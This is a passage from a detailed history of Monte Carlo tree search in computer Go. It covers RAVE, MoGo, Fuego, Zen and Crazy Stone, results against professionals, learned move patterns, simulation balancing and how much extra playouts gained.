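where N is the number of playouts that have passed through the position and k is a constant. With k = 1,000, β is 0.88 after 100 playouts, 0.5 after 1,000 and 0.18 after 10,000. Suppose that after 1,000 playouts a move has won 3 of the 10 in which the player chose it at once, and 55% of the several hundred in which it appeared at all. Its value is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.425.

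RAVE is meant to give usable estimates early. After 100 playouts from a 9×9 position, each move has had just over one direct trial on average, but it has about 50 RAVE results, because each side takes a given point in about half of all playouts. These results are less relevant than direct trials, but their average is far less noisy. In the tests, k worked best at 1,000 or more, so the RAVE averages were the more useful guide until a position had received at least a thousand playouts.

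Gelly and Silver tested MoGo on the 9×9 board against GNU Go 3.7.10 with 3,000 playouts per move.

| Version of MoGo | Win rate against GNU Go |
|---|---|
| UCT with random playouts | 1.8% |
| UCT with MoGo's own playout rules | 23.9% |
| The same with RAVE | 60.5% |
| The same with RAVE and learned first estimates | 69% |

Each figure comes from several thousand games, with standard errors below one percentage point. RAVE added about 275 Elo points without measurably slowing MoGo, which ran 4,300 playouts a second with or without it. The better playouts added more, about 490 points. UCT with random playouts is the closest of the four to the algorithm in the theorem, and at this number of playouts it lost 98% of its games.

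RAVE goes wrong when a move's value depends on when the player makes it. In a local fight, one nearby stone can make a move useless or turn it into the only move that works. A distant stone can also matter, since a stone in one corner may break a ladder that starts in the opposite corner and so change the value of playing it out. If a move saves a group now but is pointless three moves later, its RAVE average will consist mostly of the pointless cases. The formula reduces β as playouts accumulate, but β depends only on N, the count for the whole position. A move that starts with a poor RAVE average may therefore still have few direct results by the time the program begins to rely on them.

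An exploration bonus would eventually force the program to try such a move. Gelly and Silver described two versions in 2011, one with a bonus and one without, and UCT's convergence guarantee carries over only to the version with the bonus. They tested the version without it, which always picked the move with the highest combined value.

Their 2007 formula does include a bonus, but the 2007 and 2011 papers very probably describe the same games. Both report matches of 2,300 games with 3,000 playouts per move, and win rates of 24% without RAVE and between 50% and 60% with it, though GNU Go's level is 8 in the 2007 paper and 10 in the 2011 paper. If the games are the same, the bonus's constant in 2007 must have been zero or too small to matter.

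The program could do without an exploration bonus because RAVE already provided some exploration. A move that the search has stopped choosing still turns up in later playouts, so its RAVE average keeps changing and can rise enough for the search to choose it again. In *Adding expert knowledge and exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Chaslot, Fiter and colleagues kept an exploration term but built it from expert rules, patterns taken from game records and all-moves-as-first averages. They reported that it was more efficient than UCT's.

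### What the theory contributed

The 2006 ratings show no decisive advantage for UCB1. Crazy Stone passed 1800 on CGOS with Coulom's selection rule, while MoGo started at 1650 with UCB1. Crazy Stone also had better playouts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the selection rule. However, most of MoGo's later gains came from changes unrelated to bandit theory.

But Crazy Stone was also influenced by this kind of theory. The sampling method of Chang and his colleagues, the closest model for Coulom's algorithm, already used upper confidence bounds to decide what to sample, and its inventors had proved results similar to those for UCT. Kocsis and Szepesvári noted that the earlier proof was easier because that method drew independent samples and did not store what it learned about a position. Coulom dropped the formula but kept the principle of giving promising and uncertain options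 more trials.

The rule for dividing trials among options can also matter in itself. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested a common alternative to confidence bounds, which picks options at random but favors those that look better, and found it significantly weaker on their problems. This result does not directly apply to Coulom's rule, which resembled the alternative but also accounted for the uncertainty in each average.

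The theory may have helped Go programmers most by showing that they could use plain averages. Coulom had replaced the plain average with a mixture because he found it too slow. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the plain average eventually reaches the value of the best move if the search keeps favouring the better moves, and MoGo did well with it. The proof also requires that the program never completely abandon a move, whereas earlier Monte Carlo programs had often done so through pruning.

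It is hard to say how many researchers were persuaded by the proof itself, because MoGo began winning tournaments within weeks of the proof's publication. Gelly and Silver repeat the convergence result in both papers, so it was clearly part of the method's appeal, but they also write that their own program had dropped the term the result depends on.

The theory's influence is easier to see outside Go, since UCB1 contains nothing specific to the game. In 2011, Gelly and Silver listed successful uses of UCT in the board games Amazons and Lines of Action, in card games for several players and in real-time strategy games. A commentary in Communications of the ACM reported that many researchers wanted to apply variants of the method to problems beyond games. UCT also did well in general game playing, in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before playing it. Nobody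 can write patterns for such a game in advance, so a rule that needs only wins, losses and visit counts is more useful there than in Go.

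## Faster gains on the 9×9 board than on the full board

MoGo won one of three 9×9 games against the professional Guo Juan in 2007, and one of three against another professional, Catalin Taranu, in 2008. In August 2009 the Canadian program Fuego beat Chou Chun-Hsun, a Taiwanese professional 9 dan who had won the LG Cup, an international tournament, in 2007. According to Fuego's *Exhibition Games*, this was the first time a program had beaten a top-ranked player in an even 9×9 game. In October Chou also lost a game to MoGoTW, a later version of MoGo.

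Computer-go.info lists twelve full-board games from 2009 in which a professional gave a program a seven-stone handicap. The professionals won ten of them.

The small-board results hardly improved after that. The table totals the same list's even 9×9 games against professionals, excluding blindfold and reduced-komi games.

| Year | Professionals' wins | Programs' wins | Programs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
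| 2007 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 2008 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 2009 | 17 | 6 | 26% |
| 2010 | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| 2011 | 50 | 21 | 30% |
| 2012 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 2013 | 4 | 3 | 43% |
| 2014 | 8½ | 1½ | 15% |

Programs won about 28% of these 139 games, which would put them roughly 170 Elo points behind their opponents. The share did not rise over time, while the smallest handicap at which a program beat a professional on the full board fell from seven stones in 2008 to four in 2012. The programs of 2014 were surely no weaker than those of 2009, but the opponents varied in strength, and six of the ten games in 2014 were against programs running on laptops. The professionals had also had practice. Müller (2010), in *Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010*, mentions that Chou Ping-Chiang, Chou Chun-Hsun's brother and a 9×9 specialist, had played many games against Fuego before their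 match.

### Had programs conquered the small board?

The researchers themselves claimed slightly less than that. In *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (2010), Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues called 9×9 programs "very close to the best human level". In *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012), Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues put them at professional dan level.

The largest test took place in June 2011, when ten professionals ranked from 1 to 5 dan beat MoGoTW by 21 games to 9. In November 2012 three professionals beat Zen, a Japanese program, 6–0, and in February 2014 two others beat it 4–0. A program that wins 30% of its games, as MoGoTW did, would lose six in a row about 12% of the time and ten in a row about 3% of the time. Zen's losses suggest that it would have won somewhat less than 30% of its games against these players, although choosing its two worst matches exaggerates the evidence.

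Programs had mixed results against strong players on the 9×9 board. MoGo drew 2–2 with the amateur 7 dan Motoki Noguchi in December 2008 and won four of seven games against amateur 6 and 7 dans in Taiwan two months later. Zen lost 0–2 to Noguchi in 2011 and beat him 2–0 in 2012. MyGoFriend won a two-game match against Kim Young Sam, a professional 8 dan, in 2011, then lost two extra games to him. These results suggest that programs were about as strong as top amateurs and could beat weaker professionals, but they do not show that programs had mastered the 9×9 game.

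### Colour and komi

These scores also depend on who played White. Billouet, Hoock and colleagues report in *9x9 Go as Black with Komi 7.5* that until 2009 programs had beaten professionals only as White. MoGo then won as Black against Taranu in May of that year and against Chou Chun-Hsun in October. By the end of the 2010 Barcelona competition, Fuego's record against professionals was two wins and one loss as White and three losses as Black.

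The komi of 7½ helps explain this. Chinese rules count a player's stones and the points they surround, so on a 9×9 board the two players' scores total 81 unless some points stay neutral. Black's lead is therefore normally odd, and raising the komi from 6½ to 7½ turns every seven-point lead for Black from a win into a loss. The experts Rimmel and colleagues consulted thought 7½ was too high and suggested 6½.

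After Barcelona, Chou Chun-Hsun estimated that MoGo and Fuego would win at least six of ten 9×9 games against him if they always had White, although he rated the best programs at only amateur 1 dan on the full board. The professionals' 21–9 score against MoGoTW could fit his estimate. If each side had White in half of the games and the professionals won all of theirs with White, MoGoTW won nine of its fifteen games with White, or 60%.

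But in March 2011 MoGoTW played 21 games against professionals, always with White and with a komi of 7½ or 8½, and won only seven. A program with a 60% chance of winning each game would win seven or fewer about once in 80 such matches. Colour does not explain Zen's 6–0 loss either, since the komi in those games was 7, which makes a seven-point lead for Black a draw.

### Opening books

An opening book is a store of moves that a program plays without searching. Books matter more on 9×9 than on the full board because an early mistake can decide the game. In one of Fuego's Barcelona games, which lasted 45 moves, the professional thought the result was settled by move 12.

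Programmers either wrote their opening books by hand or had computers build them, and both methods produced errors. Fuego's handwritten book of 2009 contained a diagonal third move that people considered good at a komi of 6½ but was not aggressive enough at 7½. MoGo used a huge book built by a cluster of computers. In August 2009 Chou Chun-Hsun judged that this book had left MoGo in a bad position with both colours, and he won both games. Zen stored very few opening moves, and the experts approved of its openings.

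Rimmel and colleagues thought that strong players could easily correct the opening books. Müller saw a deeper problem with automatically built books, which rely on one program's playouts and so can recommend a lost position if that program misjudges it. By 2010 MoGo with a new book for White was winning over 90% of its games against MoGo with the old book, but Chou Ping-Chiang beat it with both colours in Barcelona.

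### One event on three boards

At an event in Taipei in June 2011, four professionals faced the same four programs on all three board sizes, which makes it the most direct comparison of the sizes. The professionals won 6–2 on 9×9 without a handicap and 6–2 on 19×19 while giving six stones. On 13×13 they gave two stones, received a komi of 3½, and split the games 4–4. Eight games on each board allow only a rough comparison, but the programs needed about six stones on 19×19 to win a quarter of their games, as they had on 9×9 without a handicap.

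Other 13×13 results fall between those on 9×9 and the full board. Zen won three of six games against amateur 7 dans between 2011 and 2014, though in one of its wins the komi was only half a point. In 2012 Ishida Yoshio, a professional 9 dan, beat Zen despite receiving only half a point of komi, and Chou Chun-Hsun easily beat Fuego on the same terms. Müller wrote in 2010 that a few years earlier it would have been unthinkable for a program to put up a good fight against strong players on 13×13 with only two handicap stones.

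### Why the full board is harder

The full board has 361 points and the 9×9 board has 81, so a playout on the full board takes about four and a half times as many moves. In the time a program needs for 70,000 playouts on the empty 9×9 board, it completes about 15,700 on the full board, and it must divide them among about four and a half times as many legal moves.

| If the program divides them evenly | 9×9 | 19×19 |
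|---|---|---|
| Playouts for each first move | 864 | 43 |
| Playouts for each first move and reply | 11 | 0.12 |

Tree search gives more playouts to promising moves, so it searches those lines much deeper. In one Barcelona game Fuego's main line was 63 moves long, but in Müller's view only the first few made sense. A tree that is reliable for a few moves covers a fair part of a 9×9 game of perhaps 60 moves, but very little of a full-board game, for which Gelly and colleagues give about 300 moves as typical.

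The full board also has room for several fights at once. Suppose that two separate fights each last six moves, with three sensible choices at every move. A person can read each fight on its own, which takes at most 3⁶, or 729, lines per fight and 1,458 in total. A program searching the whole board has six choices at every move, three in each fight, and must look twelve moves ahead, which gives 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, lines. A third such fight raises the totals to 2,187 lines for separate reading and about 150 quadrillion for the whole-board search. Real fights are not fully separate, because a move in one may threaten something in another, but people can usually treat them as if they were.

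When the tree cannot settle the fights, the program relies on its playouts, whose errors also multiply. Huang and Müller's *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* describes a common 9×9 opening in which Black builds a wall through the middle and White makes a group on each side. White wins if both groups live, and a competent player can easily keep them alive. If each group survives in 60% of the playouts, both survive in only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so the program playing Black evaluates a lost game as a winning one. This helps explain the poor results with Black. In the Barcelona game that the professional considered settled by move 12, Fuego still estimated its chances at near 50% thirty moves later, and Müller had to resign for it.

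The error grows with the number of groups. If White needs all six of its safe groups to survive and each survives in 90% of the playouts, all six survive in only 53%.

### Races to capture

Playouts are especially poor at judging races to capture, in which each side tries to fill the other group's liberties first. Suppose Black's group has four liberties, White's has three, and they share none. Black needs three moves to capture and White needs four, so Black wins even if White moves first.

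In a simple playout, both sides scatter their moves over the board. If they fill Black's four liberties and White's three in random order, Black wins the race whenever the last liberty filled belongs to Black's group, which happens in four cases out of seven, or 57%. With ten liberties against nine, Black still wins with correct play but wins only 53% of such playouts. Rimmel and colleagues likewise describe playouts that give each side about a 50% chance in a race that one side has clearly won.

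The tree corrects the estimate only if it reaches the end of the race. If White starts, the race takes 6 moves in the first example and 18 in the second. Long races are more common on the full board because the groups have more room.

Fuego lost a 9×9 game to Chou Chun-Hsun in Barcelona this way. Chou knew by move 36 that he was losing, thought for a long time and set a trap, which Fuego fell into at move 40. After move 46, Fuego still estimated its chance of winning at 67%, based on 10 million playouts, because its search assumed it would get a key point in the race. Chou took the point at move 51, and the estimate dropped to 45%. Five moves later it had risen to 56%, although Fuego had lost the race.

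In a 13×13 game against the amateur 6 dan Shang-Rong Tsai, Fuego still estimated its chance of winning at 60% when it was about eight points behind near the end. Müller examined who owned each point at the end of the playouts and found that Black captured a safe white group in more than half of them. Increasing the playouts from 10,000 to 10 million improved the estimate for a race elsewhere on the board, but not for this group. Müller also followed a single playout move by move and found that two random White moves had reduced White's own eye space, killing another group that should have lived.

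Some programmers expected faster search to solve the problem indirectly. Magnus, a contributor to the computer-go mailing list, argued that a program with more search would play better moves earlier and give people no chance to complicate the game. He thought this was even more true on 19×19 than on 9×9. But Fuego had already reached a winning position against Chou when Chou complicated their game.

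Huang and Müller tested whether more playouts help in such positions. They gave ten leading programs of 2012 and 2013 two sets of 9×9 positions and raised the number of playouts from 1,000 to 128,000. The first set had 15 positions in which Black was losing to two safe white groups. Most of the seven programs that reported an estimate put Black's chances of winning between 30% and 50%, and Fuego's estimate never fell below 30%, even with 128,000 playouts. The programs did much better when extra stones made one group completely secure, since the tree search then had to resolve only one fight.

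The second set had 33 positions with a seki, a standoff in which two opposing groups share liberties and neither side can fill one without losing its own stones. Random players fill these liberties anyway. Fuego failed about half of the positions. At their best, Zen and another program, Steenvreter, solved all 33. More playouts generally helped only slightly, although Aya improved from 27 to 32. GNU Go, with its hand-written knowledge, solved 29.

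Zen also did by far the best on the first set. Its developers described its playouts as slow and full of Go knowledge, but did not publish the details. Adding such knowledge did not always help. Müller had long had a change that made Fuego much better at seki, but left it out because it made the program slightly weaker overall.

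## Learned patterns and better random games, 2007 to 2014

By 2010 the best programs searched in much the same way. Rimmel and colleagues wrote of their "many similarities" and "rare differences". Tree search still leaves the programmer to choose how the program picks moves in its playouts and which moves it tries first at a new node. These two choices account for most of the gains after 2006 that did not come from RAVE or faster machines.

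### MoGo's playout rules

MoGo chose each playout move by trying a few rules in order. If the opponent's last move had put some of MoGo's stones in atari, one move from capture, it played a random move among those that saved them. If there were none, it played on one of the eight points around the last move where the surrounding 3×3 square matched a hand-drawn pattern. These patterns covered standard contact moves, such as cutting two stones apart. If no pattern matched, it captured stones anywhere on the board if it could, and otherwise played a random move.

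On the 9×9 board, these rules raised MoGo's score against GNU Go from 41.2% to 80%, about the same gain as in the group's earlier test.

Restricting the patterns to the last move's neighbourhood turned out to be essential. When Wang and Gelly let MoGo look for the same patterns all over the board, its estimates became less accurate, probably because a local rule makes each side answer the other, so threats in a playout usually get a reply. Brügmann's Gobble had lost games because the random opponent in its simulations ignored threats. Wang and Gelly concluded that sensible sequences mattered more than good individual moves, though they wanted more experiments to confirm it.

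### Moves as teams of features

Wang and Gelly also suggested that a program might learn its patterns instead of having a programmer draw them. The simplest way is to count how often strong players choose a pattern when it is available. This ignores the alternatives, so a pattern that experts passed over only because they could capture something bigger will look worse than it is.

In 2007 Coulom's *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* rated patterns with the Bradley–Terry model, the theory behind Elo ratings. He treated each position in a game record as a contest between all the legal moves, which the expert's move won. Each move has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of all the legal moves. For example, three legal moves with strengths 4, 2 and 1 have chances of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

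A move usually has several features. It may capture stones, lie next to the previous move and match a known shape. Coulom treated the move as a team of features and multiplied their strengths. Suppose the second move in the example also touches the previous move, and that this feature has strength 3. The move's strength rises from 2 to 6, the total becomes 11, and the chances change to 4/11, 6/11 and 1/11. Multiplying strengths is the same as adding Elo ratings, and it means the program needs one number per feature rather than one for every combination.

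To find the strengths, the learning program starts them all at 1 and revises each in turn by the rule

new strength = W / Σ (C/E).

W is the number of times experts chose a move with the feature. The sum runs over all the positions. E is the total strength of the legal moves in a position, and C is the combined strength of the feature's teammates in that position.

Suppose a feature has no teammates, appears on one of three legal moves in each of ten positions, and was chosen by the experts in five. In the first round each C/E is 1/3, so the new strength is 5/(10/3), or 1.5. Suppose the other two moves then have a combined strength of 6 in each position. E is now 7.5, and the next revision gives 5/(10/7.5), or 3.75, because a win counts for more against strong competition. Further rounds bring the strength toward 6, at which the model gives the move a 50% chance, matching the experts' five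 choices in ten positions.

Coulom trained the model on 652 games between strong players on KGS and tested it on another 551. Training took about an hour. The model's first choice matched the player's move 34.9% of the time. The learned strength was 30.7 for capturing to rescue stones newly in atari, 11.4 for rescuing them by extending, and 0.06 for putting one's own stones in atari.

He considered this the best prediction rate in the academic literature, but the published rates are only roughly comparable. Wistuba et al. (2012) later pointed out that they came from training sets of between 652 and 181,000 games and from very different numbers of patterns. A system by Stern, Herbrich and Graepel, which used the largest of these sets, predicted openings much better than Coulom's, probably because it had memorised standard openings, but predicted the middle of the game much worse.

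Used alone, without any search, Coulom's model was a "terribly weak Go player". It chose good-looking moves and made huge blunders.

### Widening the tree and starting with an opinion

In the playouts, where speed matters, Crazy Stone used only the model's features that are quick to compute: 3×3 shapes, captures, extensions, self-atari and contact with the previous move. In the tree, it used all the features to decide which moves to search.

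To cope with larger boards, MoGo had restricted which moves it searched. On 13×13 it considered only moves near certain groups of stones, which raised its score against GNU Go from 27% to 56% but meant that it could never find a good move elsewhere. Crazy Stone instead added moves gradually. Once a node had received as many playouts as the board has points, the program searched only the moves that the model ranked highest, adding the nth move after about 100 × (1.4ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) playouts. On the full board it started with five moves, and reached ten after about 2,000 playouts and twenty after about 60,000. Coulom called the method progressive widening. Guillaume Chaslot and others invented it independently.

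Given enough playouts, the search would try every move, but the formula delays the first trial of the fiftieth move until after 1.4 billion playouts, so in practice the search ignores moves that the model ranks that low.

Coulom tested both uses against GNU Go 3.6, with 170 games per version on the small board and 192 on the large one.

| Patterns in playouts | Progressive widening | Wins on 9×9, 1½ minutes per game | Wins on 19×19, 32 minutes per game |
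|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 38.2% | 0% |
| yes | no | 68.2% | 0% |
| yes | yes | 90.6% | 37.5% |

With 128 minutes per game, the full version won 57.1% on 19×19. The two uses together were worth about 480 Elo points on 9×9. On the full board, a program that loses all 192 games would probably win fewer than 1.6% in the long run, which puts the gain at 600 points or more. This is consistent with the figure of about 600 that Coulom gave to a forum of chess programmers in *A Go algorithm for chess programmers to try*. The patterns in the playouts may have helped on 19×19 too, but their effect can't be measured in a program that loses every game.

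Gelly and Silver added knowledge to the tree in another way, by giving each new move an initial estimated win rate that counts as 50 playouts. If a move starts at 70% and wins 3 of its first 10 real playouts, its average is 38/60, or 63%. If it wins 300 of its first 1,000, its average is 335/1,050, or 32%. A wrong initial estimate wastes some playouts, but real results eventually outweigh it.

Gelly and Silver tried four sources for a move's starting estimate: 50% for every move, the move's average result from two moves earlier, MoGo's hand-written rules, and a function that another program, RLGO, had learned from self-play. The learned function worked best. RLGO scored a position by adding up weights for small arrangements of stones, up to 3×3, and after each move it adjusted the weights to bring its estimate closer to the estimate for the next position.

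### Stronger players, worse playouts

Gelly and Silver then used RLGO's function to pick the playout moves as well. With little or no added randomness, it won over 90% of its games against MoGo's playout rules when neither side searched, but it did poorly inside the search. With 5,000 playouts per move against GNU Go at its lowest level, MoGo won 48.6% of its games with its own rules, 9.4% with the learned function and 8.9% with random moves. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error. Speed does not explain the poor result, because each version had the same number of playouts. At equal time the learned version would have done even worse, since it completed 150 playouts a second against 4,300.

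They also ran 1,000 playouts from each of 200 positions that people had scored by hand. MoGo's rules came much closer to the right values than any version of the learned player.

Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, offered the explanation that a playout has to end with the right result on average but doesn't have to contain good moves. They called a way of choosing moves strong if each move loses little, and balanced if the losses of the two sides cancel out.

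They illustrated this with an artificial game of 100 moves that starts level. If one player loses 0.1 points per move on average and the other 0.2, both are strong, but after 50 moves each the second has lost five points more than the first. The playouts therefore show an average five-point lead for the first player in a level position, and running more of them will not remove this error. If both players instead lose 0.5 points per move on average, single playouts vary by about five points in either direction, but these errors cancel, and the average of 30 playouts is usually within a point of the true score.

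They then wrote an algorithm to train for balance. Fuego first estimated the value of each training position with a search of 10,000 playouts. The algorithm runs a batch of its own playouts from the position and compares their average result with Fuego's value. A second batch measures how the average would change if each pattern weight were slightly higher, by comparing the patterns of the moves played with those expected. If Black wins too rarely in the first batch, the algorithm shifts the weights to make Black win more often. The batches are separate so that the same lucky playouts don't distort both measurements.

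Silver and Tesauro tested this on 5×5 and 6×6 boards with 107 pattern weights. The table gives Elo ratings for each way of choosing moves, first when used directly as a player and then when used to choose playout moves in a simple Monte Carlo search without a tree.

| How the program chose playout moves | 5×5, alone | 5×5, in search | 6×6, alone | 6×6, in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 1031 | 0 | 970 |
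| Trained to imitate expert moves | 671 | 1107 | 569 | 1047 |
| Trained to win, 20,000 games | 816 | 1234 | 531 | 1104 |
| Trained to win, 100,000 games | 947 | 1159 | 850 | 1023 |
| Trained for balance | 719 | 1367 | 658 | 1301 |
| Fuego's own playout rules | 356 | 689 | 374 | 785 |

Between 20,000 and 100,000 training games, training to win strengthened the player but weakened the search on both boards. Training for balance beat the best alternative by 133 points on 5×5 and 197 on 6×6. A version that needed less computation, because it balanced only each move and its reply, did as well on 5×5 but gained little on 6×6.

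In tests on tiny boards without a tree search, Fuego's rules did worse than random moves, although Fuego was among the strongest programs on 9×9. Its programmers had tuned the rules for larger boards and for use with a tree search, so such tests are a doubtful guide to what would help a real program.

### Balancing a tournament program

*Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice* (2010), by Huang, Coulom and Lin, tested simulation balancing on Erica, Huang's program, which combined UCT, RAVE and learned patterns. Another researcher had earlier tried to repeat the original result on 9×9 with little success, perhaps because of a bug. Erica's playouts used 2,051 patterns of 3×3 points and seven features related to the previous move. Huang and colleagues took 5,000 positions from Erica's games against itself and had Erica evaluate each with 100,000 playouts, so the method no longer needed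 a stronger program to evaluate the positions.

On the 9×9 board, Erica won 6.8% of its games against Fuego with random playouts, when both programs ran 3,000 playouts per move. Coulom's method, trained on 150,000 full-board game records, raised this to 68.9%, and balancing raised it to 77.9%. The 77.9% figure is among the best of several dozen measurements. Neighbouring points in the same training run lie between 73.5% and 76.8%, so the real gain over Coulom's method was probably nearer seven percentage points than nine. Against GNU Go, with only 300 playouts per move, balancing gained three points, which could be chance.

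The two methods gave some moves quite different strengths. Balancing gave a capture that rescues stones in atari a strength of 151, compared with 32 from the expert games, and raised the strength of a decisive move in a short capturing race from 32 to 142. Strong players sometimes delay such moves to play something better, but a playout has no way to determine when that is safe. Balancing also favoured some ugly shapes. Huang and colleagues guessed that these make playouts more likely to end with the right result for whether a group lives, but could not explain most of them.

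On the full board, Erica scored 42.0% against GNU Go with the weights from expert games and 33.2% with the balanced ones. A full board has about 4.5 times as many points, so moves next to the last one face more competition in the playouts. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the strength of that feature by the same factor, the balanced version recovered to 41.2%, still no better than the version with expert-game weights. The balanced weights came from 9×9 positions, so the test shows that balance on one board size does not carry over to another. Balancing on 19×19 positions might still work, but it would need reliable values for those positions, which programs of the time were bad at producing.

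### Open and secret programs

Fuego was open source, as was Pachi, by the Czech programmer Petr Baudiš. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes Fuego's playouts, which were close to MoGo's. They saved stones from capture, captured when possible, and matched a 3×3 pattern near the last move. Huang's thesis, *New Heuristics for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, set out Erica's methods. Coulom published his pattern method but not Crazy Stone's code.

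Zen was a commercial program. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) described it as having almost no Go knowledge, but a reader corrected this, writing that Zen's playouts had used hand-coded knowledge from the beginning, with many patterns and special code for ladders, seki and capturing races. The reader's account is second-hand, but it agrees with the developers' own description. Huang and colleagues add that Zen, like Crazy Stone, learned from game records.

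The programs with secret code were probably a little stronger. In May 2011 Pachi beat Chou Chun-Hsun, a professional 9 dan, with a seven-stone handicap, and in August Zen beat a professional 6 dan with five stones. By Wedd's rules the two results are only one stone apart, and each is a single game. Programmers could read Fuego's and Pachi's code, but they still had to find out for themselves which additions had made Zen better.

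### The full-board record, 2009 to early 2015

Zen rose on KGS from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, had offered in 1997 to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won that bet in December 2010 by beating Many Faces 4–0, but lost a rerun against Zen by three games to one in January 2012.

Handicap games against professionals, from the list on computer-go.info, show the same rise and then a stop.

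| Date | Program | Professional | Stones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Zen | Aoba, 4 dan | 6 | lost |
| November 2010 | Zen | Aoba, 4 dan | 6 | won |
| August 2011 | Zen | Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 | won |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 5, then 4 | won both |
| June 2012 | Zen | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan | 4 | won |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | 4 | won |
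| March 2013 | Zen | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | 4 | lost |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | 4 | won |
| March 2014 | Zen | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | 4 | lost |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 | won |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 3 | lost |

By Wedd's rules, a win over a 9 dan with four stones puts Zen at about 5½ dan, close to its KGS rank. Readers of the blog post doubted that rank. One put Zen at about 3 dan on the European scale in slow tournament games, because people make more mistakes than programs when they play fast. In 2014 Franz-Josef Dickhut, a European 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 without a handicap. Four games are little evidence of a rank, but the result fits a program at 4 or 5 dan better than one at 3 dan.

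Bigger machines do not fully explain the improvement up to 2012. Zen used 26 cores against Hayashi in 2011. Seven months later it played Takemiya, a stronger opponent, with 22 cores and one fewer handicap stone.

The handicap then stayed at four stones. Between March 2012 and March 2015, Zen, Crazy Stone and the Korean program DolBaram played thirteen four-stone games against professionals, not counting an event in India for which the list does not identify the winning and losing programs. They won six of eight in 2012 and three of five afterwards. Nine wins out of thirteen suggest that four stones was slightly more than the programs needed, perhaps by one stone. But Cho beat Crazy Stone at three stones, and in June 2015 a professional 2 dan beat Zen at three.

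Some of the standstill comes from how progress was measured. The organisers of the Densei-sen, a yearly match in Japan, chose a four-stone handicap for most games, and a program can improve by half a stone without changing the results. Even so, programs that had gained four KGS grades in three years should have gained more than half a stone in the next three.

### Why the gains slowed

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in July 2014 that progress had been slower "over the past few years", but they still expected tree search with "a dash of knowledge" to reach the level of the best human players.

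By then, programs already had sensible playouts, widening and priors, each of which could add hundreds of Elo points, but only once. The remaining weaknesses were in positions like those in Huang and Müller's tests, where more search hardly helped. Each weakness therefore needed its own piece of knowledge in the playouts, where added knowledge can upset the balance. Silver and Tesauro reported that programmers found it surprisingly hard to improve MoGo's rules without breaking their "magic formula". A programmer who commented on the 2012 blog post estimated that nine out of ten reasonable-looking additions made a program weaker, and that it could take thousands of games to find out.

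Those games took a lot of computing time on the full board. Coulom's 192 games at 128 minutes each would occupy one processor for 17 days and leave a standard error of 3.6 percentage points in the win rate. Confirming a gain of 20 Elo points takes more than five times as many games. Programmers saved time by testing with few playouts, but a change that helps a shallow search may not help a deep one. Huang and colleagues, for example, gave Erica 1,000 playouts per move on 19×19. Huang, Coulom and Lin reported in *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go* that time management was one of the few areas where full-board tests still found large gains.

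A limit in the pattern models explains why Zen and Crazy Stone stalled better than secrecy does, though secrecy may have held back the weaker programs. Coulom's model adds up the ratings of separate local features, so it cannot represent a move that is good only because of a particular combination of features, or because of stones on the other side of the board. He suspected this limit in 2007 and suggested rating common pairs of features separately. Because widening relies on the model's ranking, any move that the model badly misjudges stays out of the search. Programs needed to predict expert moves much more accurately, and in 2014 researchers began to achieve this with neural networks.

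## What more processors bought, 2007 to 2014

Programs with tree search, unlike HandTalk and its rivals, could always use a faster computer to run more playouts. After 2007 programmers ran them on machines with eight cores, then hundreds, then thousands, and some measured how much stronger the programs became.

### What a doubling was worth

In early 2008 Don Dailey, who wrote programs for both chess and Go, ran a large study on the 9×9 board, partly on volunteers' computers. He entered many copies of MoGo, each running twice as many playouts per move as the copy below it, and did the same with FatMan, a much weaker program. According to Grace, the series started at 64 playouts for MoGo and 1,024 for FatMan, which made the two about equally strong. At that level MoGo's better methods made up for a 16-fold difference in playouts, or four doublings, though a FatMan playout may have taken less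 time.

Dailey fixed GNU Go's rating at 1800 and rated the other programs relative to it. The forum member topazg copied MoGo's ratings for the higher levels in *Computer are strong?!*. Dailey gave the lower ones in a message that McIntyre (2008) forwarded to GNU Go's developers in *Is Rémi correct?*. The message also gives a second set of ratings, from up to 500 games per level in which MoGo played only GNU Go. The table shows the average gain over three doublings at a time. Dailey numbered his levels, and comparing his ratings with topazg's puts his level 1 at 128 playouts.

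| Playouts per move | Elo gain per doubling, main study | Elo gain per doubling, against GNU Go only |
|---|---|---|
| 128 to 1,024 | 289 | 236 |
| 1,024 to 8,192 | 168 | 102 |
| 8,192 to 65,536 | 137 | 101 |
| 65,536 to 524,288 | 96 | not tested |
| 524,288 to 4,194,304 | 67 | not tested |

The usual figure of 100 Elo points per doubling therefore holds for only part of the range. The gains are so large at the bottom because 128 playouts are fewer than two for each of the 81 possible first moves. They are smaller at the top, probably because extra playouts do little to correct many of the remaining errors, such as misjudged races to capture.

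Dailey ran the second test because Coulom had argued that games between versions of one program exaggerate its progress. In the main study, MoGo gained 1,782 points between levels 1 and 10. In the second test, against GNU Go alone, it gained 1,315, about a quarter less. Dailey had expected some difference but was surprised by its size. He had set GNU Go to level 10 in the second test and level 8 in the main study, and further games suggested that level 8 was stronger. This difference would shift all of MoGo's ratings by a similar amount, so it should have little effect on the gain per doubling.

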